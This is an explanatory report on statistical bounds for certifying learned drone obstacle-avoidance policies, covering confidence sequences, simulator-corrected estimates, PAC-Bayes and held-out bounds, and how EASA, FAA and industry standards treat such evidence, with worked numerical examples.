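A confidence sequence allows the developer to check the results after every flight. It can work like a game with play money. The developer starts with one unit and before each flight stakes half of the current sum on success, at odds that would be fair if the collision rate were exactly 10%. A success multiplies the sum by 1.056 and a crash halves it. If the true collision rate is 10% or more, the game is at best fair, and the chance that the sum ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore stop at any time after the sum reaches 20 and claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 10%. This takes 56 flights if none ends in a crash, and each crash adds about 13 successful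 flights to the number needed.

Roboticists have mostly used such methods to compare policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a test that can stop early when one of two policies is clearly better. *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (2026) reports that testing in sequence reduces the amount of testing needed by 25 to 35%, for graded scores as well as pass-or-fail results.

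In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to rankings. Ranking ten policies means comparing 45 pairs, and a plain Bonferroni correction would give each pair 1/45 of the permitted error. Once their method has settled a pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs. It also directs new trials to policies that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier rigorous methods. A ranking is only a preliminary step towards certification, because the best of ten policies may still crash too often.

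### Many simulated flights and a few real ones

Real flights are the scarce item in all of this, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* proposes a way to stretch them. Its method, SureSim, adds a correction from a few real trials to an average over many simulated ones:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Here f is a simulated score and Y is a real one. The second sum runs over n environments in which the robot did the task both in reality and in a simulated copy. Suppose a drone succeeds in 93% of 2,000 simulated layouts. In 20 further layouts, it succeeds 18 times in reality and 19 times in simulation, a difference of 5 percentage points. The estimated real success rate is therefore 93% minus 5 points, or 88%, and a confidence interval accounts for chance in both sums.

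The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual flights, not just the average. If simulation and reality disagree in one flight in 20, the differences Y − f have about half the variance of the real outcomes. If the simulator gets the overall rate right but predicts individual flights no better than chance, the differences have twice the variance of the real outcomes, and the simulations make the estimate worse. In tests with simulated robot arms, SureSim needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials, but in one case in the study the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To guard against this, one variant reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval based on real trials alone.

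A 2026 evaluation framework for robot arms, *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation*, uses the same estimator with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from photographs. Drones would need something similar, because every environment, including those flown only in simulation, has to come from the real distribution. The developer would still have to scan 2,000 places, although the drone would physically fly in only 20 of them.

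For very low failure rates, simulation no longer reduces the number of real flights needed. Suppose a fault missing from the simulator crashes one real flight in 1,000. Simulated flights cannot reveal it, and 4,600 real flights would miss it 1% of the time. Any method that stays valid for an arbitrary simulator therefore needs about 4,600 real flights to support a failure-rate bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence, the same number as without a simulator.

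### Held-out, PAC-Bayes and scenario bounds

Neither PAC-Bayes bounds nor bounds from the scenario approach need a separate test set. The scenario approach treats each sampled environment or trajectory as a constraint on the design, and many of its bounds rely on compression. If training on 1,000 layouts gives exactly the same policy as training on ten of them, the other 990 had no influence on the result and can serve almost as a test set. The bound must be looser than one from a true test set, because nobody knew beforehand which ten layouts would matter.

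In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) use compression to learn a safety certificate from trajectories. The certificate is a function V of the system's state that is at most zero wherever the system may start and positive wherever it is unsafe. V may rise only slightly at each step, so that it cannot get from its starting values to its unsafe values in T steps. The bound limits the probability that V rises more than allowed at some step of a new trajectory. If it never does, the trajectory is safe, so the bound also limits the probability that a new trajectory is unsafe.

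Earlier methods of this kind needed a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can change, and their guarantees deteriorated exponentially as the number of state variables grew. Rickard and colleagues' method doesn't need that limit and largely avoids the exponential deterioration. But their sample consists of trajectories of one system, so a guarantee for new obstacle fields would require drawing a new field for each trajectory.

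The next table compares the three approaches at 99% confidence for a developer whose policy never fails in 1,000 layouts. The compression figure comes from a simple textbook version of the argument, and newer scenario bounds can be considerably tighter.

| Method | Use of the layouts | Bound on failure rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 500 for training, 500 for the bound | 0.009 | One frozen policy |
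| PAC-Bayes, 100 candidate policies | All 1,000 for both | 0.013 | Any weighting of the 100 policies, including a single one |
| Compression, ten decisive layouts | All 1,000 for both | 0.057 | The result of one fixed training procedure |

The held-out bound is also tighter when the policy sometimes fails. For a policy that collides in 7% of layouts, testing on 500 held-out layouts gives a bound of 0.101, compared with 0.119 from PAC-Bayes with all 1,000. This assumes that training on the other 500 produces a policy as good as training on all 1,000, which was nearly true for Majumdar and colleagues' simulated ground vehicle. PAC-Bayes may do better when every layout is a costly scan of a real place and training on only half of them makes the policy noticeably worse.

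Generating new layouts in simulation takes almost no effort. Majumdar and colleagues made 100,000 test runs with their ground vehicle. Those runs would have supported a held-out bound of about 0.09 for the policies trained on 100 layouts, which is about half their PAC-Bayes bound.

An authority also has to take less on trust with a held-out test. Somebody has to show that the developer fixed the prior before seeing the layouts if the bound is PAC-Bayes, or that the training procedure would return the same result from the smaller set if it is a compression bound. In a held-out test the policy is frozen, so the authority can draw the layouts and count the failures itself.

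## What do aviation authorities ask of a learned drone function?

Neither European nor American law currently requires a generalisation bound for a drone, whether from a held-out test or from PAC-Bayes. The evidence a manufacturer or operator must provide depends mainly on where the drone flies and whom it could hurt. EASA has published objectives for learned functions, one of which is to provide generalisation bounds. But EASA wrote these objectives mostly for systems that recognise, predict or advise, and they are poorly suited to a policy that steers a drone through obstacles.

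### Three routes to permission

European law sorts drone operations into three categories. In the open category, a pilot keeps a drone of less than 25 kg in sight and within 120 metres of the ground, and the operator needs no authorisation. The category excludes autonomous drones, which are those whose pilot cannot intervene. A learned policy can therefore fly in this category only under a pilot who can take over, and no authority examines how the developer trained it.

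Flights out of sight or over a town usually fall into the specific category. The operator's application for an authorisation includes a risk assessment, and the usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Its authors are JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. In outline, it has three steps:

1. The operator works out the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this risk class.
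2. The operator then works out the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft in the intended airspace.
3. The two results give a level from I to VI. The higher the level, the stronger the evidence that the operator must supply for a list of safety objectives, which cover the drone's design, its maintenance, the crew and the weather.

For people on the ground, SORA aims at no more than one death per million flight hours. If λ is the rate at which the operator loses control of the drone and d is the average number of deaths each time, the target is

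$$\lambda \, d \le 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour}$$

If one loss of control in 1,000 kills somebody, the drone may go out of control at most once in 1,000 hours. SORA's tables reflect this trade-off, so a drone flown over empty farmland can be much less reliable than one flown over a city.

SORA doesn't treat learned functions separately, so an operator whose drone has a learned policy must present evidence for it under the general design objectives. At the lower levels, that evidence can be little more than a declaration. At level IV, EASA verifies the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate.

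The certified category covers the riskiest operations, such as carrying passengers or flying a large drone over crowds. Its rules and methods resemble those for crewed aircraft. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test it. The amount of work depends on an assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to D for those whose failure would have a minor effect.

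These methods do not suit neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives test coverage as an example. For critical software, engineers check that their tests have exercised all of the code, because code that never ran during testing could hide a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network is free of faults. Engineers also can't trace the weights back to individual requirements, because the two don't correspond.

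### The studies with Daedalean

EASA began working with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software, to find a replacement. In their first joint project, in 2019 and 2020, they examined a neural network that uses camera images to guide a landing. They studied how such a network generalises and how a guarantee about its performance on unseen images might fit into a safety assessment.

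The main product was a development process that engineers draw as a W. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through testing. The W adds a second V for learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those for the whole system.
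2. They collect and label data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of model and the measures of success, train candidate models, and compare them on the validation set.
4. They evaluate the trained model on the test set, which includes establishing what performance they can guarantee on new data.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as required.
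6. They check independently that they handled the data correctly throughout, then verify the whole system.

A generalisation bound belongs in the fourth step. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set may invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully. When developers choose among many policies, the one with the best score may just have been lucky.

The second project, in 2020 and 2021, used a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, and focused on the later steps. A guarantee for the trained network doesn't automatically cover the version on the aircraft, because converting the network to run there may round its weights or remove parts of it. For a drone policy, the simplest solution is to convert the policy first and then compute the bound from rollouts of the converted version.

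Neither report has legal force. The second carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about any future certification.

### What the concept paper asks about generalisation

EASA turned these ideas into a list of objectives. The current list is in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, from March 2024. The objectives aim mainly at learning assurance, which requires evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the resulting component generalises well enough. Four of them directly concern bounds.

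| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify the data; for safety-related uses, the suggested method keeps the test set free of any data point from the training and validation sets |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment |
| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" |

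For LM-04, EASA defines a generalisation gap G as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The bound is a statement that this gap is probably small:

$$\Pr\,[\,G < \varepsilon\,] > 1 - \delta$$

This has the same form as the bounds for drones. In the earlier worked example, a policy with a training cost of 0.07 had a bound of 0.119 at 99% confidence, so ε was 0.049 and δ was 0.01. EASA does not set values for ε or δ. The applicant proposes acceptable levels, which depend on the use.

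As an example of how to compute ε, EASA gives a classical formula based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the family is. With N training examples,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

If d is 10,000, which is small for a neural network, then ε is 0.23 with a million examples and 99% confidence, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong 23% of the time. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples.

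Following the first Daedalean report, EASA observes that bounds for large models are often too loose to use unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, but it leaves applicants free to use tighter ones if they find them. Veer and Majumdar's results for a neural network suggest that PAC-Bayes bounds with a well-chosen prior are a candidate.

In the meantime, EASA lets applicants obtain bounds during testing if they have a large separate test set. A held-out bound is therefore already a practical way to meet LM-04 under EASA's guidance.

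A bound computed from a held-out test set does not fit well with LM-14, however. EASA seems to assume that the applicant will predict a bound from theory and then check it on the test set. If the bound was computed from the test set, checking it against the same data is circular. The applicant would need a second test set, or would have to persuade EASA that a held-out bound needs no further verification. EASA asks only for recorded evidence that the bound is valid, and expects to refine this requirement.

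Even when theory provides a bound, it is unclear how strong the test evidence must be. Suppose the applicant claims a failure rate of at most 11.9%, and the policy then fails in 50 of 500 test layouts. The measured rate of 10% is consistent with the claim, but the test alone can only limit the failure rate to nearly 14% at 99% confidence. An authority that wanted independent confirmation of the claim would have to ask for a bigger test.

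### Perception models and policies in a loop

EASA wrote the 2024 guidance mainly for supervised learning, with some initial objectives for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels. It left reinforcement learning to a later issue. The worked examples include the Daedalean landing system and tools that suggest radio frequencies to pilots, forecast how fast an aircraft will climb, and detect damage in images. The example closest to a drone policy is probably an automatic taxiing system, studied with Boeing, which operates only on the ground.

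The difference matters because a policy influences its own future inputs. A system that misreads one image from a landing camera will soon receive another, and it can be tested on a fixed set of images. When a policy turns a drone left, the next images show what is on the left, so a policy with different weights would have received different images.

A bound on errors per image doesn't give a useful bound on crashes per flight. For example, an obstacle detector might be wrong in 1% of images, on a drone that processes 50 images per flight. If the errors are independent, about 39% of flights contain at least one. That share could be as low as 1% if the errors all occur together in particular places, and it rises to 50% if no flight contains more than one. Whether an error causes a crash depends on the rest of the drone. These figures also assume that each kind of image is as common in the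 test set as in flight.

PAC-Bayes control and held-out tests avoid the problem because each example is a whole environment. The wording of LM-04 does not rule this out, but an applicant would need to agree with EASA that the data set consists of environments. An applicant who counted images instead could claim 50,000 data points from 1,000 layouts and report a far smaller ε than the evidence supports.

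Other restrictions in the 2024 guidance would keep most drone policies out anyway:

- **How the policy learns.** A policy that imitates recorded human flights counts as supervised learning. One that improves by flying in a simulator and receiving a cost is closer to what EASA calls reinforcement learning, and this probably includes the policies of Majumdar's group. EASA also refuses systems that go on learning in service.
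- **Who is in charge.** EASA distinguishes between systems that assist a person (Level 1), systems that act under a person's full oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation (Level 3), where people monitor remotely or not at all. The guidance stops at Level 2. A delivery drone that finds its own way between buildings is almost certainly Level 3.
- **What a failure could do.** For now, EASA accepts no learned components at assurance levels A or B. A policy whose failure could drop a heavy drone on a crowd would probably need one of those levels, unless a conventional backup made the failure less serious.

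The guidance is not binding in itself, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed, but it can become binding in a particular project. When a design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, EASA can write a special condition that the applicant must meet. According to EASA's roadmap for artificial intelligence, it has already used the concept papers for this purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

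### What MLEAP found when it tried the methods

EASA knew that nobody had shown how to meet its requirements, so it commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find concrete methods for guaranteeing generalisation, checking that data are complete and representative, and testing robustness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. EASA is not bound by their conclusions, which are summarised in its *MLEAP* final report of May 2024.

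The researchers tested several generalisation bounds on small models and then applied them to aviation tasks. The bounds on the generalisation gap could be precise for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep neural networks were inconclusive. The researchers also found that a better score on some measures based on the size of a network's weights can go with worse generalisation.

They therefore recommend supplementing bounds with other evidence, including statistical hypothesis tests and simulation under different scenarios. Their reason, which also applies to drones, is that every bound rests on assumptions about the data that are hard to check. They sorted the influences on completeness and representativeness into more than fifteen factors. No tool they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all the tools needed expert interpretation. For a drone, this means an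 authority could check the arithmetic behind a bound fairly easily but would have no standard way to check that the sampled layouts represent the real ones.

One of the three aviation tasks concerned drones. ACAS Xu, a system that keeps an unmanned aircraft clear of other aircraft, takes its advice from large lookup tables, and the task was to train a neural network to reproduce them. This is still supervised learning, because the right answer is known for every entry. A bound would limit how often the network departs from the tables, not how often the drone comes too close to another aircraft. The other two tasks were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech and finding damage in images of aircraft.

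The project gave some attention to flight over time. In its work on robustness, it reviewed reachability methods, which calculate the states a vehicle can reach when a network controls it step by step. These methods give worst-case guarantees, as do the funnels of Gurgen and colleagues.

### The European position in late 2026

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules under task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a method that the authority has agreed in advance will satisfy a rule. An applicant may propose another method but must show that it works equally well.

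EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It covers assistance to people and human–AI teaming, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. The 2024 guidance has much the same scope, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the official description of the task, names it as the basis. The final specifications will therefore probably require something like LM-04 and LM-14.

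Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The second proposal matters more for drones, because the general specifications have no direct connection to a drone operator's authorisation until EASA amends the drone regulations. The regulations it intends to amend include the two that govern the open and specific categories and the one on the airworthiness of certified drones.

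The guidance is further along than the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, including operations with no person present. This is the first EASA guidance whose scope clearly includes a drone that learned to fly by trial and error and then flies alone. It is still a draft, and the final version would be guidance rather than a binding rule.

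| Document | Status in September 2026 | Would it cover a policy trained by trial and error that flies alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations on the open and specific categories | Binding | Yes in the specific category, with nothing particular to learning |
| Concept paper, second issue (March 2024) | Guidance; can bind a project through a special condition | No |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Draft; comments closed | No |
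| Concept paper, proposed third issue (June 2026) | Draft guidance; comments closed | Yes |
| Second rule proposal | Not yet published | Not yet known |

Extending the scope to reinforcement learning leaves open how to measure generalisation there. A workable objective would have to specify what counts as one independent example, whether the error is a wrong command or a failed flight, and who decides how often each kind of environment occurs. It would also have to address training in a simulator. Under the 2024 guidance, test data should ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data as a complement. For obstacle avoidance, that would mean thousands of real flights or scanned sites. EASA already makes one exception: if a network imitates a high-fidelity model, its test set may come entirely from that model. Extending this exception to learned policies would require evidence that the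 simulator predicts real failures.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions an authority might ask an applicant, including how the developer verified that the model performs adequately and generalises, whether the data are representative, and how the operator will notice if conditions drift after deployment. These are broad questions for an early conversation. An applicant could answer with a generalisation bound, but EASA doesn't ask for one in the paper.

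### The American approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working through individual projects and plans to generalise from them later, whereas EASA wrote general objectives first and is applying them to projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the two approaches from the applicant's side.

The FAA lists seven principles in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, and several affect drones. The FAA wants to use existing certification methods wherever they are adequate. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and will start with learned systems. It also wants to gain experience where less is at stake, and names uncrewed aircraft among the suitable testbeds. The roadmap is a strategy and imposes no requirements.

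The FAA settles the details in issue papers, which record how it and an applicant will deal with a novel feature. Bezzecchi's group describes the example of a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose this function because the risk was low. It has assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted the network's design and operational design domain, a description of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then agreed to a means of compliance for the network.

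This agreement shows what evidence the FAA will consider for a neural network, but the network does a very different job from a drone policy. It approximates a calculation that engineers can still run, so they can compare its answer with the correct one for any input. Flight through an unfamiliar forest has no correct answer to compare with, so engineers can judge a drone policy only by the result of the flight.

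In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six properties for which it expects requirements and evidence. Two resemble parts of a generalisation bound. "Expected error" is a statistical measure of the model's error in use, much like expected cost. "Level of confidence" is a quantitative assessment of how good the output is. This is vaguer than the bound's 1 − δ and could also refer to the uncertainty of a single prediction. The other four are precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

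The FAA is also concerned that a standard could put too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. This concern may favour held-out bounds, because a held-out test evaluates the finished product, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound also depends on when the developer fixed the prior.

American drone rules, like European ones, depend on the operation. A drone of under 55 pounds (25 kg) that stays in its pilot's sight needs no airworthiness certificate. For routine flights out of sight, the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, in August 2025. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets consensus standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining a type certificate. A generalisation bound would then be required only if a standards committee wrote it into an accepted standard. The final rule may differ from the proposal in its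 details.

### A joint standard

European and American authorities avoid conflicting demands on conventional software by accepting the same industry standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) has been writing an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The new standard uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and sets out activities for managing data, designing and verifying the model, and installing it on the aircraft.

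Bezzecchi and colleagues described the standard while it was a draft. Its first release was scheduled for mid-2026 and was to cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A and B. A published standard is still an industry document, and it gains regulatory weight when an authority recognises it as a means of compliance. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking, and the FAA directed its concern about process over product at this draft.

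The limit to levels C and D would exclude many of the operations where a bound on collisions would be most valuable. The standard could still apply to a learned policy where a crash would harm few people, or where a separate system limits the consequences.

### Has any authority accepted a bound for a drone policy?

None of the European or American material described here shows an authority accepting a generalisation bound as evidence for a learned drone policy. An authority could have done so without making it public, since much certification correspondence is confidential. That would be surprising, because EASA's 2024 guidance excludes reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, the 2026 draft that includes them is not final, and the FAA's best-documented case is a system that advises on cruising altitude.

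An operator in the specific category doesn't have to wait for any of this. Nothing in SORA prevents an applicant from submitting a held-out bound as part of the evidence on design, and a national authority could decide how much weight to give it. But the authority would have no agreed criteria for judging the sample of environments or the simulator, and another authority might judge the same evidence differently.

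## How would a bound enter a certification case, and is it small enough?

No published certification case for a learned drone policy appears to rely on a generalisation bound, but two proposals cover most of the steps such a case would need. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) works through a certification argument for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes requirements for policies that learn by trial and error, and describes them as an initial framework.

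Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a drone that carries parcels from a depot to nearby villages. About ten times per flight hour, the drone's learned policy has to steer it past trees, poles or wires. Each of these events is an encounter. The hazard is that the drone hits something, falls, and injures somebody on the ground. A certification case could link that hazard to a bound in seven steps.

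| Step | Evidence | Why an assessor might reject it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the operation and hazard | Routes, weight, height, people below, and the ways a wrong command could injure someone | A hazard is missing, such as a fall onto a busy road | Both proposals |
| Define the cost | A rule that scores each encounter as 0 or 1 | Some collisions count as partial successes | Neither, for a drone |
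| Define and sample the operational design domain | Written limits, and a record of how the developer drew each environment | The mix of conditions differs from the real operation | Durand and colleagues on the mix, Ribeiro and colleagues on the simulator |
| Freeze the policy | A digital fingerprint of the software, and a log of who saw the test environments | Developers trained on test environments | Both proposals |
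| Compute the bound | Every outcome, and the calculation | Repeated runs in one layout count as separate environments | Neither; Durand and colleagues estimate a failure probability instead |
| Add other protections | Tests of the safety filter and parachute, and population data | The protections fail in the same conditions as the policy | Both proposals, but without hourly figures for a drone |
| Monitor in service | Flight hours, collisions and interventions | The log doesn't show which interventions were necessary | Ribeiro and colleagues, on retraining |

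### What does the policy have to achieve?

Durand and colleagues begin with a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list each function, how it could fail and how serious the failure would be. In their example, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, so it may occur at most once in a billion approaches. A missed runway is less serious, so they allow at most one in 10,000 approaches.

The second figure is much higher because the network doesn't move the controls. Other software checks whether the detected runway has a plausible shape and compares the resulting position with those from other landing aids. A drone policy that steers directly has no such checks unless the manufacturer adds them, so the same allowance doesn't automatically apply.

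Ribeiro and colleagues sort applications into levels A to D, according to how serious a failure would be and how much authority the policy has. A drone that chooses its own path while flying over people would probably be at level A or B, since a fall could kill somebody. An applicant must meet the requirements of its own level and all the levels below it.

For this hazard, the cost should be 1 whenever the drone touches an obstacle or comes down out of control, and 0 otherwise.

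### Which environments count?

Durand and colleagues define the operational design domain as an exhaustive list of conditions together with the proportions in which the manufacturer expects them. A bound needs these proportions, but they are easily lost. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart give an example from aerial refuelling. They start with a requirement that a camera system work under clear and cloudy skies, refine it into four lighting conditions, and require each condition to supply 25% of the images in the main data sets.

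Testing each condition equally often ensures that none is neglected, but the resulting bound applies to an equal mix of conditions. If a drone collided in 1% of encounters under three lighting conditions and 9% under the fourth, its collision rate in the test would be 3%. If the fourth condition made up 60% of real encounters, the rate in service would be 5.8%. The developer can avoid this mismatch by computing a bound for each condition and weighting the bounds by the real proportions.

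An assessor also has to check what counts as one example. To keep their data sets independent, Durand and colleagues never put images from the same landing in both the training and certification sets. Their certification set contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. A drone manufacturer with nine independent flights and no failures could claim a failure rate of at most 40% at 99% confidence.

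Xwing trained its network on every runway where its aircraft were expected to land, so that no runway in service would be new to it. Durand and colleagues call this "healthy overfitting". A developer could likewise train a bridge-inspection drone on every bridge on a fixed list, and its bound would then cover changes in weather and light at those bridges. The approval would have to exclude any other bridge. A delivery drone that may be sent to any address needs a bound that covers new places.

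If the sample comes from a simulator, Ribeiro and colleagues' requirements become stricter from level D to level A. At level D, the applicant only has to declare that the simulator fairly represents the operation. At level A, the policy must train in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, and the applicant must test all possible ranges of disturbance.

One of their requirements conflicts with the purpose of a generalisation bound. At levels A and B, they would restrict neural-network policies to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. Taken literally, this would forbid flight through any new obstacle layout. An applicant would have to persuade the authority that testing a random sample of layouts is an acceptable substitute.

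### Freezing the policy and testing it

In the process that Durand and colleagues propose, a separate team holds the certification data, runs the model on them, and returns only the results. If the model fails, this team may describe the failures to the developers in general terms but may not release the examples. Even a general description reveals something about the test set, so a valid bound for the next version needs fresh environments.

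Under the proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues, retraining at level A or B requires a new certification, because it can change how the policy responds to situations it previously handled well. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), an article on drone computing, criticizes approvals of this kind for staying fixed while AI systems change. But a bound computed for the old policy gives no guarantee for the retrained one. Repeating the test takes far fewer resources in simulation than in real flight.

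Durand and colleagues estimate the probability of failure rather than computing a bound on it. They use Bayesian safety validation, an algorithm that fits a simplified model of where the network fails and uses it to choose the next simulated test. In their example, the algorithm varied the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. They stopped it after 33 iterations, for illustration, when the estimated failure probability was 0.0058 per approach, 58 times the permitted figure.

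This method needs far fewer runs than random testing, but an assessor could object that its result is an estimate and depends on how well the simplified model fits. A held-out bound of 0.0001 would take about 46,000 independent approaches without a failure. Obstacle layouts are also much harder to describe with a few numbers than landings are.

Durand and colleagues then suggest that the applicant could meet the target by activating the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it works well. Such a restriction would suit drones. Because the applicant would choose the limit after seeing the results, an assessor should ask for a new test within that limit.

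### From one encounter to one hour

Safety targets usually apply to an hour of flight, but a bound applies to one rollout. The 11.4% bound on the Swing's cost covered one five-second crossing among obstacles. An hour spent entirely among obstacles would contain 720 such crossings, so a drone could have up to 82 expected failures and still satisfy the bound. With ten crossings an hour, the bound would allow up to 1.14 expected failures. Expected failures add up even if the crossings are not independent. A real drone would stop at its first crash, so these totals apply to a fleet in which crashed drones are replaced.

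*Computing on the Fly* similarly warns that 99.9% accuracy may be good enough for recommending products but catastrophic in flight control. At that accuracy, a controller that makes ten decisions a second would make 36 mistakes an hour.

To get from collisions to injuries, let m be the number of encounters per hour, p a limit on the probability of collision in each one, and q a limit on the probability that a collision causes serious harm. Then

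$$\text{expected serious harms per hour} \le m\,p\,q$$

Suppose the delivery drone has a held-out bound of p = 0.01, which takes 459 environments without a failure at 99% confidence. With m = 10, it may collide up to once in ten hours. If the target is one serious harm per million hours, then

$$q \le \frac{10^{-6}}{10 \times 0.01} = 10^{-5}$$

so at most one collision in 100,000 may hurt somebody seriously.

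Testing that figure directly would require crashing 460,000 drones, which is impractical, so the manufacturer would have to calculate it from separate factors. Suppose the falling drone endangers an area of 5 square metres and its parachute fails once in 50 times. Where 100 people live per square kilometre, all outdoors, the average number of people in the area is 0.0005. Multiplying by 1/50 gives q = 0.00001, which just meets the target. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, q would be 0.0005, which is 50 times too high.

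An assessor could challenge every part of this calculation. Trees often line footpaths, so there may be more people below an average collision than below an average point on the route. A parachute that opens reliably at 100 metres may not have time to open at 10 metres. If the parachute's failure rate also comes from tests with 99% confidence, the two limits hold together with only 98% confidence. The calculation also leaves out failures of the drone's computer, whose rate has to be added. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a similar way of including generalisation bounds in hazard rates, and they point out that the hardware running a learned component can fail too.

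### When can protections be multiplied?

q is the probability of harm once a collision has happened, so the formula does not assume that collisions and injuries are independent. It would be wrong to measure a protection under ordinary conditions and use the result as q.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much a system's failure probability can depend on whether its parts fail independently. They imagine three versions of a program that vote on each output, once a second. Each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about 0.00000001. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 0.01.

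Experiments give little reason to assume that different versions of a program fail independently. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. For very reliable systems, testing can't determine whether failures are independent either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably never show it.

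A drone's policy and safety filter are likely to fail together when they share a sensor. If each misses one obstacle in 100 because the depth camera can't detect thin wires, both will miss the same one in 100, not the one in 10,000 that comes from multiplying their rates. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which a filter has to keep small drones apart using position data degraded by satellite positioning errors. Running every test with the filter on avoids the need to multiply the rates.

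### Why are very low rates so hard to show?

A manufacturer could try to rely less on other protections by proving a much lower collision rate. At 99% confidence, a bound of one in a million per encounter requires about 4.6 million independent environments without a failure. A crew that flew at 20 newly drawn sites every day would need about 630 years.

Some formulas make the requirement even larger. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, recommends using Hoeffding's inequality to plan a test for a failure rate of one in a billion. At 99% confidence, that inequality gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ runs, while the formula for a test without failures gives 4.6 billion.

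Butler and Finelli reached their pessimistic conclusion for conventional software. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long a test would run, on average, before one failure appeared. If each test input takes 0.1 seconds, the average time depends on how often the system receives an input.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
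|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

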